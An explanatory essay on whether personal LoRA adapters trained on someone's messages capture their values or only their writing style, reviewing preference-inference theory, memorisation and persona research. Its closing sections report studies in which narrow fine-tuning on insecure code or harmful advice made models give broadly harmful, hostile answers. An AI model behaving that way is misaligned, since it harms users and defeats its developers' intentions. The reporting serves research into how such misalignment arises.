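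The units become a problem again when a person's consistency varies between situations. Suppose the pharmacist would have a 73% chance of refusing a better-paid job with a long commute, which makes b(uA − uB) equal to 1. If b is the same for both decisions, she cares half as much about avoiding the job as about avoiding the shift. But she might be very consistent about the familiar texts (b = 2) and unsure about an unfamiliar job offer (b = 0.5). Then uA − uB would be 1 for the shift and 2 for the job, so she would care twice as much about avoiding the job. A twin that could avoid only one of them for her could easily choose the wrong one.

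### Separating goals from mistakes

The problem goes well beyond the logistic model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person as a combination of goals, which they call a reward function R, and a way of pursuing them, which they call a planner p. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. Together, the two produce a policy π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation:

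p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann show that even an observer who knows a person's behaviour π perfectly can't work out their goals R from it, because for any goals there is a planner that turns them into exactly that behaviour. The proof uses a planner that ignores the goals and always outputs π.

Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and found that this doesn't help. For the pharmacist, these explanations would all be close to the shortest possible:

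- She wants nothing, and just does what she does.
- Her only goal is to do whatever she in fact does, so she always succeeds.
- Her only goal is to avoid doing whatever she in fact does, and she always fails.

Each one needs only a description of her behaviour and a few more lines of code. Even if an observer ruled these out, every sensible explanation would have a mirror image that reverses all of her goals and has her pursue the worst outcome instead of the best. The mirror image predicts the same behaviour and is only slightly longer. The woman with b = −1 is a small example.

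Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. For instance, people will pay more for a box of chocolates after thinking about an irrelevant high number, so a sensible explanation has to separate how much of the price reflects this bias from how much reflects a love of chocolate. One objection is that a person's real goals and ways of thinking produce their behaviour, so they may also provide the shortest description of it. But this objection doesn't rule out the mirror image.

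A model can still predict what someone will do, because all of these explanations predict the same behaviour and an adapter can learn it without identifying the right one. The difficulty arises when a model has to improve on the person's choices. Gwern wants a guardian angel to produce what its user would produce, only better, which requires distinguishing the user's past mistakes from their good choices. For example, if the pharmacist regrets half of her refusals, a twin that refuses even more reliably would not improve on her choices.

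### Assumptions, new situations and stated reasons

People regularly work out what others want despite this result. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that no amount of observation can supply them.

The most common assumption is that people choose better options more often and make mistakes at random, as in the logistic model with a positive b. It fails when the mistakes are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early and still misses the deadline. Random error can't explain why students finish late much more often than early. A model could correct for this if it included people's tendency to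 underestimate how long work takes. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) makes the general point that anyone who knew both a person's behaviour and exactly how they were irrational could deduce their preferences, but nobody knows that much about a real person.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from behaviour instead. They simulated agents that moved around a grid towards rewards while being overconfident, short-sighted or easily tempted by smaller rewards nearby. They had to assume that each agent planned in the same way across similar tasks. They also had to either assume that the agent was close to optimal or already know its goals in some of the tasks. Learning the biases gave better results than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network they used to represent planning was inaccurate, which worsened the results by more than learning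 the biases improved them.

Seeing someone in many different situations also helps, but not on its own. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think from his confident play that his hand is better. Watching Alice play when she already knows Bob's cards could settle this only if the observer assumes she isn't trying to get the opposite of what she wants. Most people would readily assume that, and varied situations then tell you a great deal, which is why forty texts about the same kind of shift are poor data.

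Written messages can reveal more than a list of choices because they sometimes include reasons. If the pharmacist tells her sister "it's my only night with the girls", that favours one explanation of her refusals over the others. But relying on this reason means assuming that she is sincere and understands her own motives. She may give her manager a polite excuse, for example. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

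Gwern's solution is for the guardian angel to ask the user when it is unsure what counts as good or bad ("you just ask your principal!"). Treating the user's answer as correct is also a normative assumption, but a reasonable one. If a value is a priority that someone would stand by on reflection, then what they say on reflection is strong evidence about it, much stronger than a quick reply, and arguably part of what makes the value theirs.

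### Could a few good questions be enough?

Gwern argues that a model needs little information to capture how one person differs from others. Personality and moral values seem to vary along few dimensions, so describing one person might take only thousands of bits. On this view, the person doesn't have to write millions of words if the model gets the right data.

There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to rank Schwartz's ten values, so specifying one ranking takes about 22 bits. If the pharmacist had a separate ranking for each of forty kinds of situation, in the spirit of Mischel and Shoda's if–then patterns, all forty would take fewer than 900 bits. A small adapter can store thousands of times as much.

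Collecting those bits is harder than storing them. Gwern suspects that recordings of everyday life suffer from a "curse of exploration", because most days are predictable and people rarely do anything unusual or answer strange hypothetical questions. For example, if the pharmacist's forty text replies to the same offer are independent, only the number of refusals gives information about her inclination to refuse. That number can be anything from 0 to 40, so the replies provide at most log₂ 41 ≈ 5.4 bits about that inclination. Forty different yes-or-no questions could provide up to 40 bits if the model had no idea how she would answer each one.

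The best questions are those on which rival explanations disagree. The two below would separate three explanations of her refusals:

| Explanation | Offered a shift a week ahead, with the children at home and a lift back | Offered a shift at five o'clock that day, with the children at their father's and a lift back |
|---|---|---|
| She puts evenings with her children first | Refuses | Accepts |
| She says no to anything sprung on her at five o'clock | Accepts | Refuses |
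| She can't get home after the last bus | Accepts | Accepts |

If every real offer came at five o'clock, with the children at home and no lift, all three explanations predict a refusal each time, so another forty texts wouldn't show which one is right.

Someone still has to think of the questions, and Gwern has used language models to do this. The prompt tells the model to read an essay or interview, list many possible questions, and write several answers the person might give to each before choosing the most interesting question. Gwern finds that answers to such questions bring out beliefs that might never have appeared in millions of words of ordinary writing.

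Several studies suggest that relevance matters more than volume. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave models more of a user's posts, errors didn't fall steadily and sometimes grew. The St Petersburg researchers got better results on some measures from shorter, more relevant parts of an interview. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025) reports that interviews designed around psychological theory made the differences between simulated people more like those between real people, and helped predict personality-related behaviour. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* recommends that chatbot interviewers draw out detailed answers relevant to the trait being assessed, because short answers without context limit accuracy.

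The evidence for few dimensions is less direct. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, language models received 816 people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire and predicted their answers to nine other questionnaires. The correlations between questionnaires in the predicted answers closely matched those in the real ones, with an R² above 0.88. This suggests that a model can infer a lot from a few scores about how human characteristics correlate. But a model could correctly predict that anxious people tend to be less satisfied with life and still be wrong about an anxious man who is content.

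A small amount of information also helps only if the model can apply it. Di Cursi and colleagues gave their models each user's true Big Five scores and had them answer the questionnaire as that user. This should have been easy, since the scores summarise the answers. GPT-4 did well on extraversion and neuroticism, even for people with unusually high or low scores. The three smaller models tended towards typical answers for at least some of these people.

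A kilobit of answers is also not enough if the questions are general. In the study of 2,058 Americans, the prompted twins closed only about 56% of the gap between guessing and people's own consistency. Each person had answered more than 500 questions across the whole study, and a five-point answer carries at most 2.3 bits, so each gave roughly a kilobit. The questions weren't tailored to each person, so Gwern could fairly reply that many of the answers were predictable. But then the low estimate depends on finding good questions for each person, and researchers have not yet shown that a model can do this reliably for values.

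Wright and colleagues' results count somewhat against Gwern's low opinion of everyday records. Their models scored people's traits well from rambling thoughts and video diaries, which are about as ordinary as data get. Zhu and colleagues asked specific questions and got almost nothing from prompting. Perhaps everyday talk is good enough for judging broad traits, such as how anxious someone is, but much less informative about which of two things they would give up. A fair test would collect both everyday talk and answers to specific questions from the same people, and compare how well each predicts choices they seldom have to make.

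Direct questions are also least reliable for those rare choices, because people often form a preference on the spot when a choice is unfamiliar. If the twin asked the pharmacist about a care home for her mother, it could train on her answer, but it should treat that answer as provisional and ask again if her mother became ill.

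## What does an adapter learn from a person's writing?

The pharmacist's messages probably contain some evidence of what she cares about. An adapter trained on them will pick up that evidence only if it helps predict her next token, and most of what makes her messages predictable has little to do with her values.

### Content and expression

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style!*, describe an author using two probability distributions. The content distribution, C_a, covers what author a tends to write about. The expression distribution, S_a, covers how the author puts a given piece of content c into words, which is what they mean by style. The text anyone can observe comes from both at once:

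T_a(t) = ∫ S_a(t | c) dC_a(c)

The probability that the author writes passage t is the probability that they choose a particular content times the probability that they word that content as t, summed over all possible contents.

Suppose the pharmacist refuses 90% of her manager's offers and words 30% of her refusals as "sorry cant tonight x". She would answer 27% of offers with that message. A colleague who refuses 45% of offers, but uses those words for 60% of refusals, would also send it in reply to 27% of offers. Someone who knows only the probability of the message therefore can't tell how often its sender refuses, or how often she words a refusal that way.

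The cross-entropy loss takes the logarithm of this probability, which turns the product into a sum:

−log₂ 0.27 = −log₂ 0.9 − log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.15 + 1.74 = 1.89 bits

Training lowers the total, and a bit saved on the wording counts for as much as a bit saved on the decision.

Values would enter mostly through C_a. Wang and colleagues don't divide content any further, but it helps to separate the topic from the claim or stance that the writer takes on it:

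C_a(c) = P(topic) × P(stance | topic)

The pharmacist's values mainly affect the second factor. When she writes about overtime, they influence whether she complains about missing bedtime or is pleased with the money. They also affect which topics she brings up. But her bus timetable affects her stance on overtime too, so even a model that predicted her stances perfectly might not have learned her values. Her wording may also reflect some of her values. For example, "careful" and "fussy" can describe the same behaviour in a colleague, but "careful" is more approving.

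Whether learning her stances helps an adapter predict her messages depends on the training prompt. If the prompt contains only the manager's offer, the adapter has to predict both her decision and her wording. If the prompt already states the decision, as in "write a message refusing the shift", the adapter only has to predict the wording, and learning what she would have decided doesn't help. Many systems that imitate a writer are trained with prompts that state the decision.

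### Why training learns style first

Suppose the pharmacist writes her sister a 500-token letter about work. An adapter can predict 400 of the tokens slightly better by learning her style, such as her punctuation and favourite words. Another five tokens carry her stance, such as the "no" in "I said no to the promotion". Training makes no difference to the prediction of the remaining 95.

| Tokens | Number | Probability before training | Probability after training | Gain per token | Total gain |
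|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style-bearing | 400 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.26 bits | 105 bits |
| Stance-bearing | 5 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 3 bits | 15 bits |

Style accounts for about 88% of the improvement, even though each stance token improves more than eleven times as much as each style token.

The imbalance is even greater at the start of training. For each token, training pushes up the model's score for the correct answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives it. The first pushes total 400 × 0.7 = 280 for style and 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 for stance. Pushes add up fully only if they all require the same change to the weights. The style pushes often nearly do, because she leaves out capitals whatever she is writing about. So the adapted model will probably pick up her style before it makes the decisions she would.

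The adapter could still learn her values. Once the model predicts her wording as well as it can, the gradients from the style tokens roughly cancel out, and the stance tokens make up more of what is left to learn. A typical adapter has enough capacity to learn both her style and her stances. Learning a value that shows up in many letters also lowers the loss a lot. Over 200 letters like this one, predicting the stance tokens better would lower the total loss by 3,000 bits, and a single change that put family ahead of career might achieve much of that reduction. But memorising what she said on each occasion would lower the training loss at least as much.

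A low average loss doesn't show that a model has learned the stance tokens, since an adapter that learned only her style would still get 88% of the improvement. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, found an extreme version of this problem when they trained LoRA adapters to reproduce set passages word for word. Some adapters had an average loss near zero but got almost none of the passage right. They had learned nearly every token but gave a few a probability below 0.5, and one early mistake caused errors throughout the text after it. In one set of tests, a single position in the text caused 28% of the failures, and raising the rank did not fix such positions.

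Concentrating training on the tokens that the adapter had not yet learned did help. In a test of recalling phone numbers with a rank-16 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, this raised exact recall from 38% to between 61% and 71%, depending on the version of the method. A developer could similarly try giving stance tokens more weight in the loss, but somebody would have to mark them first, and Xu and colleagues tested only recall.

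### Training a model away from content

Wang and colleagues wanted to do the reverse and make an adapter concentrate on style. Their method, EDITORS, trains one LoRA adapter on many authors and tells it which author to imitate or asks it to name the author of a passage, so its results don't come from personal adapters. But it is the most direct attempt so far to pull content and expression apart inside a model. It works in five steps:

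1. GPT-4o mini rewrites every training passage as a list of plain statements, keeping names, events and claims but removing figurative language. A scene from a novel by Edward Phillips Oppenheim becomes statements such as "Forrest said that trouble had already arrived for him."
2. A first LoRA adapter, the content adapter, trains on these statements.
3. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the content adapter's weight change into UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are directions in the adapter's input, and Σ lists how strongly the adapter responds to each. Wang and colleagues keep the k strongest directions, V_k, as an estimate of where the model represents content.
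4. They build a projection, P = I − V_kV_kᵀ, which removes those directions from any input x. If content lay entirely along the first of two coordinates, the projection would turn (3, 4) into (0, 4).
5. They discard the content adapter and train a new one, the style adapter, on the original passages. Each weight matrix it modifies now computes (W + ΔW)Px instead of (W + ΔW)x.

The projection applies only to the query, key and value matrices in the attention blocks. The rest of the model still receives the content, so it can write about the subject the user requests.

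For naming the author of a passage, Wang and colleagues usually began with a warm-up, in which an adapter trained briefly on the original passages in the ordinary way. The style adapter then started from those weights. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, accuracy was as follows:

| Texts | Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning | EDITORS with warm-up | EDITORS without warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 50 authors | 67.3% | 80.4% | 66.8% |
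| Blogs, 50 authors | 65.3% | 83.8% | 62.1% |
| Literature, 30 authors | 75.7% | 82.3% | 73.3% |

With the warm-up, EDITORS was much more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, but without it, EDITORS was slightly less accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the warm-up keeps useful clues about each author's vocabulary, subjects and period. If so, these authors were easiest to recognise using both what they wrote about and how they wrote.

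To test imitation, the researchers asked each model to write in the style of each of the 30 literary authors, using seven fixed summaries such as "A group works together to survive after getting stranded." Six classifiers predicted the author of each passage, and two language models judged how well it followed its summary. BLEU measured, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many of the passage's short runs of words also appeared in the author's training text.

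| Model | Classifiers named the intended author | Followed the summary (0–100) | Overlap with training text (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 10.8% | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.3% | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| EDITORS without warm-up | 55.1% | 68.2 | 27.4 |
| EDITORS with warm-up | 54.1% | 39.2 | 45.6 |

Four of the six classifiers were EDITORS models, which could have favoured the method. EDITORS also ranked first on two independent measures of style, though these matched only about a fifth of its passages to the right author. The overlap came mostly from short phrases, and the longest run EDITORS copied was 44 characters, compared with 51 for ordinary fine-tuning.

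The two versions of EDITORS were about equally recognisable, but the one with the warm-up borrowed far more from the training text and often failed to follow the summary. Anyone who judged them only by whether they sounded like the author would have missed this. Similarly, the pharmacist's twin might sound like her because it has learned how she phrases things, or because it keeps mentioning her daughter's swimming lessons.

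EDITORS can't separate a writer's values from their subjects. When GPT-4o mini rewrites a passage, it keeps the author's opinions as claims about what the author thinks, so they become part of the content that the projection is meant to remove. The summaries in the imitation task also supply part of the stance. Given the summary "A child learns that telling the truth is better than hiding a mistake", a model imitating Oscar Wilde will write a sincere moral tale if it follows the summary, regardless of Wilde's views on moral tales.

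The plain statements may be more interesting for a digital twin. A classifier could still name the author from them 53% of the time for news, 34% for blogs and 27% for literature, compared with 2 to 3% for random guessing. What people write about is distinctive even in someone else's words. But the statements still contain names, places and traces of style, so it's unclear how much of the distinctiveness comes from opinions. To capture values, a developer would need to keep the opinions and remove the names and places, and nobody has shown how to find the two as separate directions in a model.

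### Rewriting text in one person's voice

*Small Is Enough* (Chakravorty, 2026) used true personal adapters, but for only one person. Its system, InMyStyle, rewrites AI-edited text to sound more like the user. The training data came from 487 cleaned paragraphs in about 36 scientific papers that the user wrote or co-wrote between 2012 and 2025. Three small language models each paraphrased every paragraph, giving 1,461 pairs of a machine version and an original. Chakravorty added typical AI phrases or small errors to some of the machine versions, then trained rank-8 adapters to turn each machine version back into the original. Only the original's tokens counted towards the loss.

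The test used 219 pairs from 73 paragraphs held out of training. Chakravorty kept all three paraphrases of a paragraph on the same side of the train-test split, so no adapter had trained on the answer to a test question. The base models ranged from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, but the overall score barely changed with size, staying between 0.689 and 0.695 out of 1.

The rewrites stayed close to the meaning of the input and removed many typical AI phrases. Five language models rated them 5.3 on a scale from 0 (human) to 10 (AI), compared with 6.9 for the machine paraphrases and 3.5 for the author's own paragraphs. But the rewrites showed little of the author's personal style. A classifier gave them a probability of 0.51 to 0.53 of being the author's, which is close to undecided. A separate measure of style, based on features such as sentence length and punctuation, hardly changed. Chakravorty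 concludes that the adapters mostly made the text sound more natural.

Both measures have problems. The second depended mostly on paragraph length, and the rewrites were about as long as their inputs, so the score could hardly have changed. The classifier had learned to tell the author's paragraphs from machine paraphrases, so even a high score might have meant only that a rewrite sounded human. The study also didn't compare the adapted models with the same models without an adapter, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from training on this person. Personal style is hard to detect in scientific papers with several authors, because co-authors, reviewers and journals all affect the prose. Deng's adapters were trained on fiction, which shows much more of a writer's personal style.

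InMyStyle can't show whether an adapter learns a writer's views, because the machine paraphrase already contains every claim in the original. In terms of the formula, training rewarded S_a but not C_a.

### How much of the text an adapter memorises

An adapter can also lower its loss by memorising passages. Tan and colleagues measured memorisation in bits, but most researchers give the model the beginning of a training document and check whether it reproduces the next 50 tokens exactly. A looser version of the test accepts small differences in wording.

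Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, did this with patients' medical records, which they mixed into a larger set of medical questions and answers. They repeated 30% of the records ten times. These adapters learned a task, not a person, but the results show how rank and repetition interact. For Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, exact recall was:

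| LoRA rank | Records that appeared once | Records that appeared ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 21% |
| 256 | 0.6% | 49% |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | 50% |

Rank affected recall of repeated records a lot and recall of the rest very little. Recall also increased when the researchers gave the model a longer opening, and it kept increasing with further training after accuracy on medical questions had stopped improving. LoRA memorised less than full fine-tuning in nearly all of their comparisons.

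Exact match is a strict test, because an adapter that gets 49 of the 50 tokens right still fails. So a low score doesn't mean the adapter has stored nothing.

Other studies disagree about how much these factors matter. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers and looked for copied wording, paraphrases and condensed versions of the same ideas. With rank-16 LoRA they found almost none, even when each paper appeared twenty times, whereas more than half of the samples from a fully fine-tuned model contained paraphrased training text. Bossy and colleagues suggest that GPT-2, which has at most 1.5 billion weights, is too small for the effect to appear. The method may also explain some of the difference, because Wang and Li let the models write from a blank start, which is much less likely to reveal a memorised passage than supplying its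 opening words.

*Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) uses a third test, membership inference, which is an attempt to tell from a model's output whether a given text was in its training data. By this measure, memorisation stopped increasing at a rank of about 50. Bossy and colleagues found that exact recall levelled off at a higher rank, but the tests measure different things, and detecting a training text is easier than getting the model to reproduce it.

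Personal data are usually scarce, so training tends to go over them several times, which can make the adapted model worse on new text. With InMyStyle, the loss on unseen paragraphs rose between the first and third passes for three of the four base models. For the largest, it rose from 1.33 to 1.43. *Aplaud* (2026), which also adapts models to individual users, reports that going from five passes to ten lowered accuracy from 78.6% to 76.9% on one dataset and from 65.4% to 64.3% on another. These changes are small, but they suggest that later passes taught the adapters details of the training examples that didn't carry over to new ones.

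The pharmacist's data are also repetitive in a way that medical records aren't. If she often tells friends that "the girls come first", an adapter might memorize the sentence and repeat it whenever someone asks what matters to her. That would look just like expressing a value, but it might not affect which shifts the model accepted.

An adapter trained on a published writer's work may recite text that the base model memorised in pretraining. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned models on Haruki Murakami's novels alone and found that they could then recite long passages by more than 30 other authors, which they had evidently memorised earlier. A twin of Gwern, whose essays have been online for years, might likewise quote an essay that was never in its fine-tuning data. The pharmacist's messages are private, so the base model is much less likely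 to have memorised them.

### What passing as the author shows

People often judge a digital twin by whether it could pass for the person. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran the largest such test with models tuned on individual authors. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living writers, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which may not have used LoRA.

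The researchers cut each writer's books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe in detail what happens in each one. They then trained the model to write each excerpt from its description and the author's name. For the test, the model wrote a passage from the description of an excerpt outside its training data, and writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitated the same excerpt. Readers compared the two imitations without knowing which one the model had written. When judging style, they could also see the original.

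Readers trained in creative writing strongly preferred the human imitations when the AI models had only a prompt with sample excerpts and a description of the author's style. Fine-tuning reversed this preference, and these readers then had a 74% chance of choosing the AI passage as closer to the author's style and a 58% chance of choosing it as better written. For general readers, the figures were 80% and 70%. The amount of text by each author made little difference, and the fine-tuned models' passages shared little wording with the originals.

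This is impressive evidence about style, but it shows very little about the authors' views, because the prompt supplied the characters and events and training rewarded the model only for putting them into the author's words. A related study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), calls the result "style extraction", which seems about right. A novelist's sympathies can show in how they describe a character, so the models may have picked up some of the authors' attitudes, but the readers weren't asked about them.

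An older experiment tested views more directly. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and described the results in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023). They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Experts on Dennett's work then tried to pick out his answer from the five. They succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. If an expert always either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed at random, then they recognised it only about 39% of the time:

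0.39 + 0.61 × 0.20 ≈ 0.51

On some questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than they chose Dennett's.

Here the model had to supply the position as well as the prose, and the judges knew Dennett's positions well. An answer that defended an immaterial soul would have stood out even if it sounded like him. So the results suggest the model often produced views Dennett might plausibly have held. But some of its answers misstated his views, and GPT-3's original training data probably already included a good deal by and about Dennett. The experts also only had to pick out the answer Dennett wrote, not decide whether he would have agreed with the others.

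How much passing a test reveals depends on how often a model with the wrong views would fail it. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the pharmacist's sister reads messages from her twin. A twin with the pharmacist's style and views passes 90% of the time, and a twin with only her style passes 80% of the time. If the two kinds of twin were equally likely beforehand, a pass raises the probability that this one has her views from 50% to only 53%:

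0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

If the sister asked about matters where she knew the pharmacist's views, the twin with only the style might pass just 45% of the time, and a pass would then raise the probability to 67%. Most everyday messages are more like the first case. The sister would believe either "sorry cant tonight x" or "yeah ok what time x", though perhaps only one matches what the pharmacist would have decided.

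Failing to pass as someone doesn't show that a model has their views wrong, either. In the test with literary authors, GPT-4 followed the summaries almost perfectly, but the classifiers recognised the intended author only 11% of the time. If a twin told the pharmacist's manager in flawless corporate English that she would be unavailable on Thursday evening, nobody would think she had written the message, but it could still be right about her decision.

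## Can training on particular behaviour produce a general disposition?

An adapter trained on the pharmacist's messages can lower its loss much more by learning her punctuation than by learning her priorities. But researchers have trained models only on choices between gambles, or only on faulty computer code, and found that their answers also changed on unrelated subjects. These results are the best reason to think that a personal adapter could encode something like a value. None of the experiments used a personal adapter, though, and nearly all of the training data were artificial.

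### Selecting a character the model already has

To predict how a speech, a quarrel or a novel will continue, a language model has to represent what the people in it want and how they usually behave. Pretraining therefore teaches the model to represent many characters, or personas. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic argue, as they say many others did before them, that chatbot training mostly selects and refines one persona, the helpful Assistant. On their account, each further training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would have given that answer.

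On a strict version of this view, fine-tuning works like reasoning from evidence:

P(type | examples) ∝ P(type) × P(examples | type)

P(type) is how common the base model takes a type of person to be, and P(examples | type) is how likely that type would be to produce the training examples. Suppose the base model can portray a woman who refuses nine shifts in ten and a woman who refuses half. The pharmacist's 36 refusals and 4 acceptances favour the woman who refuses nine in ten by about 2.5 million to one:

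(0.9 / 0.5)³⁶ × (0.1 / 0.5)⁴ ≈ 2,500,000

So forty short texts could be enough, because the adapter would only have to move the model towards a kind of person it can already portray, not store the texts.

Some evidence for this comes from inside models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied a model that had become broadly harmful after training on bad answers. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts called features, the researchers found that a "toxic persona" feature had become more active. Strengthening it made the model's answers more harmful, and weakening it made them less so. Marks and colleagues point out that the same feature is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so the training probably strengthened a character the model had already learned rather than creating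 a new one.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening one of them in Gemma 3 27B, which had received no harmful training, made 62% of the model's answers harmful. Fine-tuning on harmful advice made at most 35% of answers harmful. Features picked at random had almost no effect, but four-fifths of the features that the researchers picked by hand as promising didn't work either.

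Chatbot training also seems to produce preferences that show up outside the situations it covered. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task it usually prefers and a harmful one it usually avoids. Although Anthropic had trained it to write the Assistant's replies, not the user's messages, it made the coin land in favour of the preferred task 88% of the time and the harmful one 1%. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model typically gave each side of the coin about 50%.

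Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the theory explains. They think the strict comparison with reasoning from evidence goes too far, partly because chatbot training creates a few features that the pretrained model lacks. A model can also portray a character badly, for instance by making arithmetic mistakes no person would make. And they think much longer training might teach a model to pursue goals that don't belong to any persona.

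The theory is also easier to apply after an experiment than before it, because it predicts that the effects of training will spread to other behaviour but often doesn't predict which character the model will end up with. Someone who gives bad medical advice may be malicious, sarcastic or careless, and each would behave differently elsewhere.

### Inferring what the examples have in common

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a general fact that no single training example states. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the evidence isn't in the prompt when the model answers. In the best-known demonstration, *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 distances and directions between "City 50337", a code name for Paris, and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. They did the same for four other cities, each with its own code name. When asked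 which city a code name stood for, the fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time.

Another of their tasks is closer to learning how often someone refuses a shift. The researchers trained models on single tosses of a biased coin and tested whether they could tell a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The models often gave the wrong figure when asked directly. But those trained on the 80% coin gave "0.8" a higher probability than the others, which was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly.

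For two rates p and q, the number of observations needed is roughly:

n = [1.28 × (√(p(1 − p)) + √(q(1 − q))) / (p − q)]²

This gives about 121 tosses for the coins and about 80 offers for telling a woman who refuses 80% of shifts from one who refuses 90%. The pharmacist has had only forty offers. An adapter might learn from her replies that she usually refuses, but no method could learn much from them about how strong that tendency is.

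### Risky choices and very small adapters

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented choices between a safe option and a risky one, such as a small certain payment and a 50% chance of a larger one. They trained some models always to take the risk and others always to play safe. The examples didn't label either option as risky, but the models trained to take risks described themselves as risk-seeking when asked.

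A very small adapter can produce this effect. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-9B. They asked the trained model whether it preferred risk or safety, how its training had changed its choices between lotteries, and where it stood on a scale from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). All the model's answers were consistent with its training, both with an adapter on every layer and with a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix in one layer.

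At rank 1, the matrix B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so for an input x the adapter adds:

BAx = b(a · x)

Since a · x is one number, the adapter can only add a multiple of one fixed direction, b. Researchers call a direction added to a model's internal activity in this way a steering vector. This adapter has about 18,000 trained numbers, compared with 4.19 million in the earlier example. That is still enough to memorise several thousand choices, since each takes only one bit, but the model wouldn't learn how to describe itself by memorising them.

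Larger adapters also often change a model mainly along a single direction. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters, which can use up to 64 directions, on one layer of Gemma 3 12B. They compared what an adapter added at 20 positions in a training example and at 20 positions in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of these additions lay along a single line. For the model trained to play safe, the words closest to that direction included "cautious" and "lowering", but also the apparently unrelated "clarinet". Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model already represents the concept of caution and uses it for many purposes, so pushing the model towards that concept affects all those uses.

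This result is encouraging for the idea that an adapter can capture a person's values, but the questions about risk were very close to the training. If an adapter makes the concept of risk more prominent, the model will answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. That answer describes its choices well, but it doesn't show that the model would invest recklessly or recommend a dangerous climb.

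The effect also had limits. Bozoukov and colleagues trained the same Qwen model separately on gambles and on insecure code, and the two steering vectors had almost nothing in common. Using one vector to produce the self-description that went with the other worked only 10 to 22% of the time, so the adapter trained on gambles had not learned a general recklessness. In Wang, Engels and colleagues' experiments, adapters on every layer handled the risk questions well but almost completely failed to identify hidden cities and functions. Adapters on one well-chosen layer did much better. A larger adapter may have more room to fit the details of its examples. That would complicate building a digital twin, because Thinking Machines found that covering every layer works best for ordinary tasks.

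### How far a trained behaviour spreads

The broadest changes so far have come from training on bad behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. They call this emergent misalignment. It occurred about 50% of the time in the more capable GPT-4.1 and hardly at all in weaker models.

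The writer's apparent motive seems to have mattered more than the code itself. Training on the same insecure code did not make the model broadly harmful when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Marks and colleagues' theory explains this well. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program is probably malicious, but someone who writes one on request is only being helpful.

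The makers of a twin could use the same effect by including the circumstances of a choice in the training prompt. If the prompt mentions that the last bus leaves at 6.40, the pharmacist's refusal is weaker evidence that she puts her family first, and the adapter may be less likely to learn a general devotion to home from it.

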